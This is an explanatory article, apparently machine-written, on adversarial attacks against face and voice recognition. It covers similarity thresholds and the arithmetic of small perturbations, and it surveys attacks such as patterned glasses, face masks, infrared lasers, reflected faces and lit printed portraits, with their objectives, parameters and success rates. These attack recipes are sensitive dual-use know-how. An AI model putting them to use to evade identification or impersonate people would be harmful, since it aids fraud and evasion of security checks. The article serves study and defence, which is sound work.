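# Adversarial Attacks on Face and Voice Recognition, and Why Attackers Have Reason to Use Them

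## How face and voice recognition decide, and what an adversarial attack is

Face recognition software establishes who a person is from a picture of their face, and speaker recognition software does the same from a recording of their voice. Speech recognition instead turns a recording into text, or into a command that a device carries out, whoever is speaking. Phones, banks, airports and police forces use faces and voices to check or discover identity, while home assistants and dictation programs use speech recognition. Nearly all current systems run on neural networks, which are programs controlled by millions of numerical weights that developers adjust by training the network on examples.

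In an adversarial attack on a face or voice recognition system, the attacker prepares a picture, a sound or an object worn on the face to make the system err in a way useful to them. For example, a banking app might accept a stranger as the account holder, or a home assistant might transcribe an innocent-sounding voicemail as an order to unlock the door.

### From a photo or recording to a score

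A face recognition system works through a fixed sequence of steps, described in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026). A detector finds the face in the picture and draws a box around it. An alignment step then turns and scales the crop so that the eyes land in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63%. A neural network then converts the aligned crop into a template, a list of numbers (often 512) that represents the face. Some papers call it an embedding or a feature vector. No single number corresponds to a trait such as a long nose or dark eyes. Developers train the network so that templates of the same person lie close together and templates of different people lie far apart, and the later steps use only these distances.

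Speaker recognition works the same way. Software charts how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and a network turns the chart into a template of the voice. A bad telephone line or a head cold interferes with speaker recognition much as poor light or a turned head interferes with face recognition.

The last step compares two templates. In recent face systems, as Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, describe them, every template has length 1, so each face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in several hundred dimensions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two such points:

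s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two templates, and a · b is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Templates that point the same way score 1. Photos of unrelated people usually score near 0.

### Where the threshold sits

The operator sets a decision threshold, and the system declares a match when a score reaches or exceeds it. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency that runs the main public tests of face recognition, gives the usual definitions of the two resulting error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Reducing both requires a better network.

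To find a threshold in practice, Kim and colleagues looked for the score that would falsely match one in a million pairs of strangers, a common benchmark for high-security use. They drew 4,096 people at random from a large photo collection, took one picture of each and scored every pair. This gave about 8.4 million pairs of strangers, so they set the threshold where only about eight would get through. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the thresholds. The average was 0.5422 for an open-source model trained with a popular method called ArcFace, and between 0.5195 and 0.5537 for three other open models.

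These figures do not carry over to other products. Developers choose their own scales, and NIST lists examples that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100 and 300 to 10,000. The same threshold can also mean different things in two versions of one algorithm. A score is not a probability, so 99 out of 100 does not mean a 99% chance that the two pictures show the same person. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so its false positive rate varies with who is in the picture. In one NIST example, an algorithm's searches produced false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for European women.

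Systems use the score for verification or identification. Verification compares a sample with one claimed identity, as when an airport gate checks a traveller's face against their passport photo. Identification searches a whole database or watchlist for anyone who fits. It is harder because every entry is another chance for a false match. With a false match rate of one in a million and a database of a million people, a search for someone not in the database would return at least one wrong person about 63% of the time, if the comparisons were independent. Operators of automatic searches therefore set very strict thresholds. Police investigators often use no threshold and have a person review a ranked list of the most similar faces.

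An attacker may want either kind of error. In an impersonation attack, the attacker seeks a false match with another person, usually a particular one. In a dodging attack, the aim is a missed match with the attacker's own record. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a report by the EU's police agency, uses the international ISO standard's terms for the two attackers, "active impostor" and "identity concealer", and many papers call dodging "obfuscation". Impersonation is normally harder, since the attacker's template has to land in one small region of the sphere, while a dodger's template can land anywhere far enough from the dodger's own record. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, because the dodger then needs a smaller drop in score. Where investigators use a ranked list with no threshold, the dodger's record has to score below enough strangers' records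 to be left off the list.

A speech recognition network outputs a probable sequence of words rather than comparing two samples for likeness, so an error can be any of an enormous number of sentences. An attacker may only want a garbled transcript. More often, the attacker wants a particular sentence, such as a command to make a purchase, and the attack succeeds only if the network outputs that sentence or one the device treats as equivalent.

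### Why small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image network misclassify a picture by changing it in a way people could hardly see. They calculated the change by searching for whatever would most increase the network's error. The same change also fooled a second network they had trained on different pictures.

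Because of this result, researchers often treat an adversarial example as a tiny alteration of an ordinary input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broader definition, which covers any input an attacker has designed to make a model err. The input may be subtle or obvious, and it need not start from a genuine picture.

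Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a change too small to notice can affect a model's output, and most later work builds on their explanation. An image consists of many numbers. If an attacker moves each one by a small step ε in whichever direction helps, the effects add up to about ε × m × n, where n is how many numbers there are and m is the average effect of each. A larger image therefore allows a larger total effect from the same small step.

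Take a colour picture of a face, 112 by 112 pixels, a standard input size. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture holds 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the attacker's photo scores 0.20 against the target's, and the threshold is 0.54, roughly the ArcFace figure above. The gradient records how fast the score changes as each number changes. Let its average size be 0.001, so that moving a single number by 0.01 shifts the score by a negligible 0.00001. Now move all 37,632 of them by 0.01, each up or down as the gradient directs:

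37,632 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.38

The score rises from 0.20 to about 0.58 and passes the threshold. A change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which few people would notice. To dodge a match, the attacker reverses every sign, and the score drops by the same amount.

Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If a coin toss picks each sign, most of the pushes cancel, and the typical net shift is proportional to the square root of 37,632, about 194, instead of to 37,632 itself. That makes the shift roughly 0.002. Cameras and file compression add this kind of noise all the time, so a system can be very reliable on everyday pictures and still be easy to fool for someone who knows which direction to push. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that a digit-reading network trained with random noise still misread 86% to 90% of their adversarial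 images, about as many as a network trained without it.

This illustration assumes a gradient size and treats the network as linear. That treatment is exact for a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a computed change to the images raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the general rule for such classifiers: shifting every input by twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute weights, changes the score's sign. More inputs generally mean a larger sum of weights, so a smaller shift is enough. Deep networks are not linear, and their gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers commonly take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

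Recent theory addresses how much the bending protects a network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, the type long standard for images, with random weights and two possible answers. With high probability, the network's output starts no larger than some constant a, its gradient has at least some length C, and the gradient changes by no more than a third of C within a distance 2a/C of the starting image. Moving that distance downhill therefore lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the answer flips. Up to a constant factor, the distance is the image's length divided by √n, or about half a percent for our face picture. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that a single step is enough. The proof needs a fixed number of layers and applies to untrained networks, so it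 does not show how a particular face recogniser will behave, but it does undercut the idea that the weakness must come from poor training data.

### Computed, presented, injected, cloned

News reports and even research papers often fail to distinguish computed adversarial examples, presentation attacks, injection attacks, and cloned faces or voices. These labels describe different aspects of an attack, so one attack can carry two of them. "Computed" and "cloned" refer to how the attacker made the input, while "presentation" and "injection" refer to where it enters the system. A presentation attack puts something false in front of the camera or microphone. An injection attack feeds false data into the system behind them, so that the software treats a file as the live signal.

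| How the attacker made it | Shown to the camera or microphone | Fed in behind the camera or microphone |
|---|---|---|
| Computed to exploit a network | Patterned glasses, projected light, a hidden command from a loudspeaker | An image or sound file with small calculated changes |
| Copied or generated likeness | A printed photo, a mask, a replayed recording | A deepfake video or cloned voice in place of the live feed |

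Many laboratory tests send altered files straight to a model. They fit the right-hand column only loosely, because they have no camera to bypass. To do the same to a bank's app, an attacker first has to defeat whatever ties the app to the phone's own camera.

The rows differ in how the input looks or sounds to a person. A clone resembles its target closely enough that friends would recognise the face, or the voice on the phone. A computed example need not resemble the target. Kim and colleagues reconstructed faces that look little like the people they represent but still score as strong matches. Conversely, a gifted human mimic may convince listeners but, according to Europol, generally does not fool a biometric system. A high similarity score usually goes with a resemblance that people can see or hear, and attacks exploit the exceptions.

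Researchers classify these attacks differently. Europol, following the ISO standard, defines a presentation attack as anything presented to the capture device to interfere with the system, which is broad enough to include computed patterns. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, accordingly list adversarial glasses and projected patches among presentation attacks, along with 3D masks. Kilany and Mahfouz classify eyeglasses as "spoof attacks" and reserve "adversarial perturbation" for invisible noise. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) treats presentation attacks as one type of physical attack and presents its projected patterns as an alternative to photos and masks.

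Some attacks are hard to classify. Fitzsimmons and Czajka's method uses a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A sheet of glass between the face and the camera reflects a picture of another person from a tablet, and the camera records a blend of the two. The method requires no calculation against a network, but the blended image is still an input designed to make one err. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) places its method outside the ISO definition of a presentation attack, and an electromagnetic disturbance is neither an object held up to the camera nor a file inserted behind it.

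The most instructive overlap is a printed photo under coloured light. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a system with three stages. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, a quality check rejects poor pictures, and the matcher compares templates. An ordinary printed portrait fails the liveness check, so Cao and colleagues calculated a colour of light to shine on it. On a computer, they tinted the picture with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and searched for a combination that the liveness network classified as live. The search also simulated glare, changes of brightness and the way cameras record light, so that the colour would still work in a real room. They then reproduced the colour with a cheap smart bulb, and 88% of attempts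 passed the whole system.

By the definitions above, this is a presentation attack, because the attacker holds a false object up to a camera. It is also a computed adversarial example, but only against the liveness network. The matcher makes no mistake in the usual sense, because the portrait does show the target. *AdvGen* (2023) puts the computed changes in the printed face instead of the lamp's light, and those changes get the print past the liveness check. A measured success rate therefore means little until one knows which network the attacker fooled. Even a matcher that resists every altered image does not protect the system if a photo and a light bulb can get past the liveness check.

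### What a threat model states

For the same reason, security researchers ask that every attack study include a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official NIST taxonomy, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge, according to the OECD's summary. For face and voice systems, five factors matter most.

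An attacker first chooses a goal, usually either dodging or impersonation. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes dodging in mathematical terms as pushing the altered picture's template away from that of the attacker's own original photo, and impersonation as pulling it towards the target's. Impersonators also differ in whether they need to match a specific person. Getting past a door that opens for any of 500 employees is easier than getting into one customer's account.

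Attackers' knowledge of the model ranges between two extremes. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly, as in the worked illustration. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the system's answers, or nothing at all. Most real targets are black boxes because companies seldom publish their weights. Attackers usually get around this by attacking a surrogate model, a network they own, in the hope that the result will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen such transfer in 2013. Kim and colleagues point to a specific reason for it in face recognition: well-trained models arrange people in nearly the same pattern, so two faces close together in one model tend to be close together in another. Kilany and Mahfouz add a "semi-white-box" case, in which the attacker needs access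 to the model only while training a generator of adversarial pictures.

The number and kind of answers an attacker can collect matter as much as inside knowledge. Some systems reply only yes or no, while others, including several commercial services, return a score, which reveals far more. If the attacker submits a face whose template x is known from a surrogate, the score is approximately x · y, where y is the target's secret template, so each such query gives the attacker one equation about y. If a system returns the template itself, the attacker doesn't need to work it out. Kim and colleagues cite earlier score-based attacks that needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries per person, which a service with a rate limit could block or at least notice. Their own method uses at most 100.

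A digital attacker controls every number in the file, but a physical attacker has to put the change on an object, and a printer and a camera then each lose some of it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trip from the virtual to the real and back. Sound goes through a similar process when it is played over the air, through a loudspeaker and a room to a microphone, instead of going in as a file. The physical attacker also controls only part of the image. Glasses that cover a tenth of our face image can change only about 3,763 numbers, so for the same gain of 0.38, with the same average gradient, each number must move by 0.1 instead of 0.01. That is about 25 brightness steps, which is plainly visible and largely explains why adversarial glasses and stickers tend to look gaudy. To make up for the losses, attackers often optimise over a range of simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions,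 and accept a stronger pattern so that it keeps working when the wearer moves.

The last point is whether anyone is watching. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish several levels of constraint. The strictest requires that nobody could tell the altered input from the original, a looser one requires only that it look like a genuine input, and the loosest requires nothing. They criticise much of the research for assuming the strictest level without saying who would compare the two versions. An officer at a border desk sees the traveller's face and may question odd glasses. Cao and colleagues note that many door-entry systems have no attendant, so nobody would be there to notice a portrait under a purple lamp. In Gilmer and colleagues' voice-assistant example, hiding a command inside an innocent recording makes sense only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device does not then confirm the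 order aloud.

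## Experiments on face recognition with altered images, glasses, make-up and light

Experiments on face recognition usually begin with an attacker who has a copy of the network and can change every pixel value in the image. Later experiments remove these advantages one at a time, and the attacker has to compensate for each loss.

### Searching for the altered picture

Let x be the attacker's photo, t a photo of the target and f the network, so that f(x) and f(t) are templates. A digital impersonator looks for an altered picture x′ that solves this problem:

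maximise s(f(x′), f(t)), keeping every number in x′ within ε of the same number in x

Here s is the similarity score and ε is the largest change the attacker will make to any one number. The attack succeeds once s reaches the decision threshold. A dodger replaces t with their own enrolled photo and minimises s instead. Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty for the size of the change, multiplied by a constant κ, instead of a fixed limit. A larger κ made the change subtler but less likely to work.

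Attackers who can compute the gradient solve the problem by repeating one small step:

x′ ← clip( x′ + α × sign(gradient of s) )

Each round recomputes the gradient for the current picture and moves every number by α in the direction that helps the attack. Any number that has moved more than ε from its original value is then clipped back to that limit. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.002, a number can reach its limit in five rounds. Further rounds still help because the best direction for one number may reverse once the others have changed, and the extra rounds let it move back.

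An attacker with many pictures to alter can train a generator, a network that takes in a face and produces the altered version in one pass. During training, the attacker scores each result with the recognition network and adjusts the generator's weights to move the score in the desired direction. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered pictures from genuine ones, and the training penalises the generator whenever the discriminator succeeds. Once trained, the generator can alter pictures without access to the recognition network.

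Both methods use a network the attacker owns as a surrogate, and a change tuned to one surrogate may have no effect on a different model. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, argue that attackers have overlooked the remedy of building the surrogate from networks that began training with different weights. A change that fools all of these networks is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

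Digital attacks almost always work when the attacker has the target network. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, the study that began research on wearable attacks against modern face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) first tested a purely digital attack. They simulated 20 attackers, drawn at random from the 2,622 celebrities that an open network recognised, and let each change any pixel of the face. Every attempt at dodging and impersonation succeeded, and the average change to a face pixel was 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps.

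### What a wearable attack must add

A change that small is lost in printing. When Sharif and colleagues printed such patterns and scanned them back in, the average error was 22.9 brightness steps, about 13 times the size of the change. Attackers also can't alter their own skin pixel by pixel. Physical attackers therefore confine the change to an object or a patch of light, and design it to work despite the effects of the printer, the camera and the wearer's movements.

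The limited area enters the mathematics through a mask. The survey of physical attacks by Wang and colleagues gives the standard form:

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

M is 1 for each pixel the attacker controls and 0 everywhere else, and p is the pattern, which is all the search changes. In the 2016 experiment, the pattern covered the front of a pair of thick-rimmed glasses, about 6.5% of the picture.

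The pattern also has to use colours that a printer can produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours. For each pixel of the pattern, they multiplied its distances from all 30, so the product was zero if the pixel matched any of them and large if it was far from them all. The search avoided colours with large products. They also recorded how the printer distorted each colour and, for each colour they wanted, sent the printer the one that came out closest.

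Smoothness matters because a camera blurs sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and because real glasses frames do not look like television static. The usual measure, total variation, adds up each pixel's differences from the neighbours below and beside it across the pattern, so a pattern of a single colour scores zero.

The pattern on the glasses must keep working when the wearer turns or the light changes. Sharif and colleagues computed a single pattern to work across a set of photos of the wearer, and in each round they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees. Later work generalises this idea as "expectation over transformation", in which the search averages the score over random changes of angle, distance and brightness.

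For impersonation, Sharif and colleagues combined all of this in one quantity to minimise:

(sum, over the wearer's photos, of the network's error in naming the target) + 0.15 × total variation + 0.25 × unprintability

Each extra term leaves attackers less freedom to change the score. They can regain some of that freedom by altering a larger area, but the attack is then easier to notice. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a sticker attack whose success rate rose from 10% to 90.32% when the stickers grew from 0.5% to 2.5% of the image.

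### The patterned glasses of 2016

Sharif and colleagues tested printed glasses on three people, the paper's first three authors. The networks they attacked gave each person on a fixed list a probability and chose the most probable, rather than comparing templates. They built two such networks by retraining the final layers of the open celebrity model. One recognised ten people, five from the laboratory and five celebrities, and the other recognised 143, including 140 celebrities. The attackers had full white-box access to both.

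The wearers stood at a fixed distance from a good camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photos. The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper, for about 22 US cents a pair, and fixed them to ordinary glasses. Without the printed frames, the networks identified all three people correctly in every picture.

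| Wearer | People on the list | Dodging | Person to impersonate | Impersonation | Impersonation when the network needed a minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man, 41 | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| White man, 41 | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 10 | 97.22% | Her male co-author | 88% | 75% |
| South Asian woman, 24 | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
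| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 10 | 80% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Middle Eastern man, 24 | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Everyone could dodge recognition, but the Middle Eastern man needed larger frames to fool the ten-person network. With the standard frames, he failed every time. Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network had come to link glasses with him because he was the only person who wore them in its training photos. The larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture, raised his dodging rate to 80%, and he also wore them when he tried to pass as Clive Owen.

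Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of attacker and target. Two of the six attempts failed completely once the network had to reach a minimum probability before naming anyone, and two others lost part of their success. Both perfect impersonations came from the longer list of people, although one might expect impersonation to be harder with more people between attacker and target. Each percentage is based on one wearer and a few dozen photos, so it is less precise than it looks. The 16.13%, for example, fits five photos out of 31.

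The attack also looks stronger than it otherwise would because the network had to choose from a list. A network that must name one of ten people assigns each of them a large share of all possible pictures, whereas the template systems in current use reject nearly every stranger. Still, the experiment showed that a computed pattern can survive cheap printing and a moving head, which nobody had shown before for a modern face recogniser. The researchers chose glasses because people wear them anyway, so someone who went unrecognised could plausibly blame chance.

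Two years later, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, replaced the direct search with a generator. The generator learned to draw glasses frames that looked like real designs and still fooled the recogniser.

### Hats, masks and make-up

Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, moved the pattern to a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a hat. They had white-box access to the model they attacked, a version of ArcFace that was the best public model of the time. This brought the research closer to current systems, because ArcFace compares templates. The curve of a hat distorts a flat pattern. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the method bends the simulated sticker along a parabola, tilts it, and pastes it onto a photo with small random shifts in position. It then reduces the similarity score and the total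 variation together. The sticker also had some effect on other models.

The hat and the glasses needed a new pattern for each wearer. Zolfi and colleagues instead designed a single face mask pattern that anyone could wear. They did this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when masks attracted no attention. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they fitted the mask to a flat map of the face's surface, so that the simulated pattern wrapped around the nose and cheeks as a real one would. When fifteen men and fifteen women wore the real masks, the recogniser's accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with a paper version and 4.61% with a fabric one. The study had ten times as many participants as the 2016 one, so its results are much more reliable, but they cover only dodging. A mask also covers far more of the face than glasses do.

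With make-up, the attacker doesn't have to wear an odd object. Wang, Liu and colleagues compare attack types and list make-up and small stickers as the only inconspicuous printed attacks. They write that make-up can also be used for impersonation, but that its main weakness is that the attacker cannot adjust the pattern once it is on the skin, even if the light differs from the light in the simulation. Every printed pattern has this weakness, which is the main reason researchers turned to light sources.

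### Light that people cannot see

Ordinary camera sensors respond to wavelengths from about 400 to 1,000 nanometres, while human eyes respond only up to about 700. An attacker can therefore use infrared light above 700 nanometres to change the picture without changing what a bystander sees. *Invisible Mask* (Zhou, 2018) described the first attack of this kind on a face recogniser, using infrared lamps on a cap to light the wearer's face. Calculations on a large set of photos produced a usable lighting pattern more than 70% of the time. The physical evidence was much more limited, consisting of one attacker and four successful targets, as Wang, Liu and colleagues note. They add that strong infrared lamps a few centimetres from the eyes are a health risk.

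The researchers' own attack, Agile, puts a small laser diode in a pair of glasses and points it at the camera instead of the face. The lens turns the beam into a pattern of rings around a bright spot. The rings add red to parts of the picture and wash out others, which shifts the template. The two diodes cost $70 to $90 and emit at 685 and 785 nanometres. By the researchers' figures, 685 nanometres is still just within the visible range, so only the 785-nanometre diode is truly infrared.

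The effect depends on the beam's power. A weak beam leaves the person recognisable, and a very strong one keeps the software from detecting a face at all. At intermediate power, the software finds a face but gets the identity wrong. Someone trying to avoid recognition usually needs this middle range, because some gates open only after detecting a face that is not on their blocklist.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that the band of power settings that worked was narrow. They tried 190 settings against FaceNet, an open model, with five of their 15 volunteer attackers, and on average only 18 (9.4%) let the attacker dodge recognition. Impersonating a chosen person was harder. The researchers picked five targets at random from a public photo collection, and all 15 attackers tried every setting against each, for 2,850 attempts per target. The attackers never matched two of the targets. They matched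 the other three 22, 17 and 6 times, so the best rate was 0.77%.

Agile improves these odds by blending a model of the laser's rings into photos of the attackers and scoring the results against the target's photo. It then returns a short list of power settings and, for impersonation, selects which of the available attackers should wear the glasses. With this guidance, the attack reached success rates of around 80% within about eight seconds. That figure is for well-chosen pairs of attacker and target, not random ones. The full method also assumes that the attacker has the network, the photos of the enrolled people and the camera's settings, which few people outside the organisation running the system would have. The researchers also tested versions that require less knowledge, including some against commercial models.

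An attacker who doesn't care whom they match has a much easier task. In a system with 1,000 enrolled users and the open DeepFace model, each of the 15 attackers could pass as at least one user. Simulated pictures of the 15, each under 15 laser settings, matched 722, 181 or 370 different users, depending only on which of three standard formulas the software used to compare templates. The thresholds were each model's defaults, derived from a preset false match rate. Because the choice of formula alone changed the number of matched users fourfold, no single success rate should be quoted as a property of the attack.

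Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested whether an older method, Privacy Visor, still worked. Privacy Visor was a pair of glasses with infrared lamps, designed to stop software from detecting a face at all. The researchers ran two current detectors on the pictures from the paper that introduced the glasses, and both found the faces.

Some face recognition systems light the user's face with near-infrared so that they work in the dark. Xie (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, attacked these systems with patches of infrared-absorbing ink. The ink is almost invisible to people but appears as dark shapes on camera. Xie used a search to choose the patches' shapes and positions on the face. Averaged over several models, the physical attack succeeded 82.46% of the time, compared with 64.18% for earlier methods.

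In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet emitters on a hat. Their attack, UVHat, is mainly meant for dodging. Because it is a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradient to follow and instead uses reinforcement learning, which improves its choices by trial and reward, to search over shooting distance, lamp power and wavelength. Most of the trials are run in simulation, with the lamps placed on a curved surface shaped like a head and video interpolation filling in the light effects between filmed ones. Yuan and colleagues report substantially higher success than earlier black-box attacks, and success from several angles. The second result is more useful to a dodger, because Agile's beam has to point straight at the lens from a steady distance, whereas a hat gives off light wherever the wearer looks.

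Liu (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, used visible light to project full computed patterns onto faces, and simulated how skin reflects the light and how the camera's software processes the picture. The pattern can change from moment to moment, but it needs a projector aimed at the face, and anybody nearby would see it.

### A reflected face and a lit photograph

Two recent attacks put no computed pattern on the attacker. The first, by Fitzsimmons and Czajka, uses a reflected face. They considered an intruder at an unattended indoor kiosk who has no access to the model and carries a tablet and a pane of glass. Their experiment used photos of 100 people on a laptop instead of live attackers. A tablet supplied the reflected face, and a phone less than a metre away filmed the combined image through a pane of glass set at about 45 degrees. They ran 8,482 frames sampled from the videos through five open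 models.

A pane like theirs reflects only about 9% of the light from the tablet and lets through about 91% of the light from the face behind it:

captured picture = 0.91 × real face + 0.09 × reflected face

If the tablet and laptop are equally bright, the reflection barely shows. The tablet has to be about ten times as bright before the two faces contribute equally, and this was the highest ratio the researchers tested. They reached it by dimming the laptop. A live attacker would have to stand in fairly dim light to do the same, which is one reason to doubt the researchers' view that tests with people would not change the conclusions.

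The thresholds matter even more, because Fitzsimmons and Czajka set them at false match rates of 5% and 1%, which would let one stranger in 20 or one in 100 pass without any attack. The one-in-a-million benchmark for high-security use is 10,000 times stricter than the 1% rate. The table gives the share of frames that each model accepted as the person on the tablet, and the share it accepted as a third person who appeared in neither picture.

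| Open model | Reflected person, 5% false match rate | Third person, 5% | Reflected person, 1% false match rate | Third person, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% | 13.46% |

The headline figure, that ArcFace accepted 32.75% of attack frames, therefore consists mostly of matches with the wrong person. Such matches are unsurprising with 100 people in the collection and a threshold that accepts one stranger in 20. At the 1% setting, ArcFace never accepted a frame as the intended target. The results for AdaFace and buffalo_l are stronger evidence because all their false matches were with the reflected person. Repeated attempts also help an attacker considerably. At the 1% setting, buffalo_l accepted 7.26%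 of individual frames, but 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one accepted frame.

The reflection worked better for dodging. At the 1% setting, the models matched the person on the laptop in only 26% to 57% of frames. Without the reflection, three of the five recognised that person every time. The reflected images also passed most of the liveness checks in the test.

The second attack, AdvColor by Cao and colleagues, shines coloured light on a printed portrait. The attacker needs only a lamp, a photo of an enrolled person and black-box access to the system. Under this light, more than 96% of the portraits passed the liveness network, and 88% passed the whole system.

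Cao and colleagues also questioned the field's habit of ranking attacks by how hard they are to see. The industry workers they asked judged visible attacks that anybody could mount to be more dangerous to real commercial systems than invisible ones that take skill. These are opinions, not records of incidents, but they fit the threat models in the studies themselves. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, present their laser's invisibility as a major advantage, yet assume that the systems they attack are automated and often have no human observer.

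### Why a crowd camera is a different test

Nearly all of this work took place at close range with a willing subject. Agile needs the camera 20 to 60 centimetres from the face, and the reflected-face and lit-portrait methods need equipment between the person and the lens. Wang and colleagues' survey covers 40 papers from 2016 to 2024. It cites 26 works as examples of laboratory tests and only four as examples of tests in uncontrolled surroundings. Those four concern phone unlocking and apps with a built-in camera, where the user also faces the lens at arm's length. According to the survey, the field also tends to lag behind and attack older models.

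A camera above a station concourse films a person many times from changing angles, and a dodger has to escape recognition in every frame that the software checks. Suppose the glasses work in 97.22% of pictures, the rate in one of the 2016 tests, and the system checks 30 frames. If the frames were independent, the wearer would stay unrecognised in all of them only 43% of the time. At 80% per picture, the chance would be about one in 800. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real odds are better, but the success rate per photo still overstates a dodger's chance of crossing the hall unrecognised. Repeated frames help an impersonator, as the videos of reflected faces showed.

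Poor images can prevent recognition even without a disguise. *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026) tested disguises more realistically than most studies. Designers who ignored how the software works came up with 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 of them in the laboratory and turned the 19 that succeeded into seven wearable disguises. Fourteen people then walked past a camera on a corridor door, one in the ceiling corner of a hall, and one facing them as at an access gate. The open models did so badly in the corridor and the hall that the researchers ran the larger trial, with 39 people of different ethnicities, only at the gate.

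Some of Petrelli and colleagues' results contradicted earlier papers on similar objects. They conclude that the effect in those papers came from the computed pattern rather than from the glasses or make-up it was applied to. A hand-made imitation of adversarial glasses should therefore not be expected to perform like the originals.

Police systems have improved a great deal, and a laboratory's open model may be a poor stand-in for them. Petrelli and colleagues cite a 2018 British police trial in which only 8 of 42 matches were correct. In a 2022 study on sunny London streets, the software found 89% of the volunteers. It missed about one in nine even though they had made no attempt to hide, so the effect of a disguise should be measured against that miss rate.

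The same study estimated that, with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system would wrongly flag 0.017% of passers-by. If the comparisons were independent, that would be about one false match in 59 million comparisons, far stricter than the one in 100 used for the reflected faces. A threshold like that makes it very hard to pass as a particular person on the list, but easier for someone who is on it to walk past unnoticed.

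## Tests against commercial face recognition services

In most of the glasses, hat and laser experiments, the researchers had a copy of the network they attacked, but a company that sells face recognition keeps its network on its own servers. A customer of Amazon Rekognition, one of the best-known services, sends in two pictures and gets back a similarity score from 0 to 100. Amazon states in its guide to the service that customers never receive the templates. Customers choose their own threshold score for a match.

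How much an attacker can learn therefore depends on their access to the system. A bank that builds its login on Rekognition sees the scores, while a person trying to log in sees only whether the app lets them in. An attacker can open an Amazon account and buy as many scores as they like, but only for pictures they upload themselves, not for the faces the bank has enrolled. An attack is score-based if the attacker can read scores against the victim's enrolled face, and decision-only if they see only a yes or no.

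### What a threshold of 99 means

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80, to compare photos of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that 80 was the wrong setting for public safety and that it recommended 99, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But POGO, a US watchdog group, notes that on the same day an Amazon spokesperson told a news site that the company guided police to use 95 or higher.

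Amazon now recommends a threshold of 99 wherever accuracy matters most. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* says police should use the results only to narrow the field for a human reviewer. The same page gives an example that needs no reviewer, in which an employee shows a badge and a camera matches their face at 99. For online identity checks, Amazon's guide suggests a threshold such as 95.

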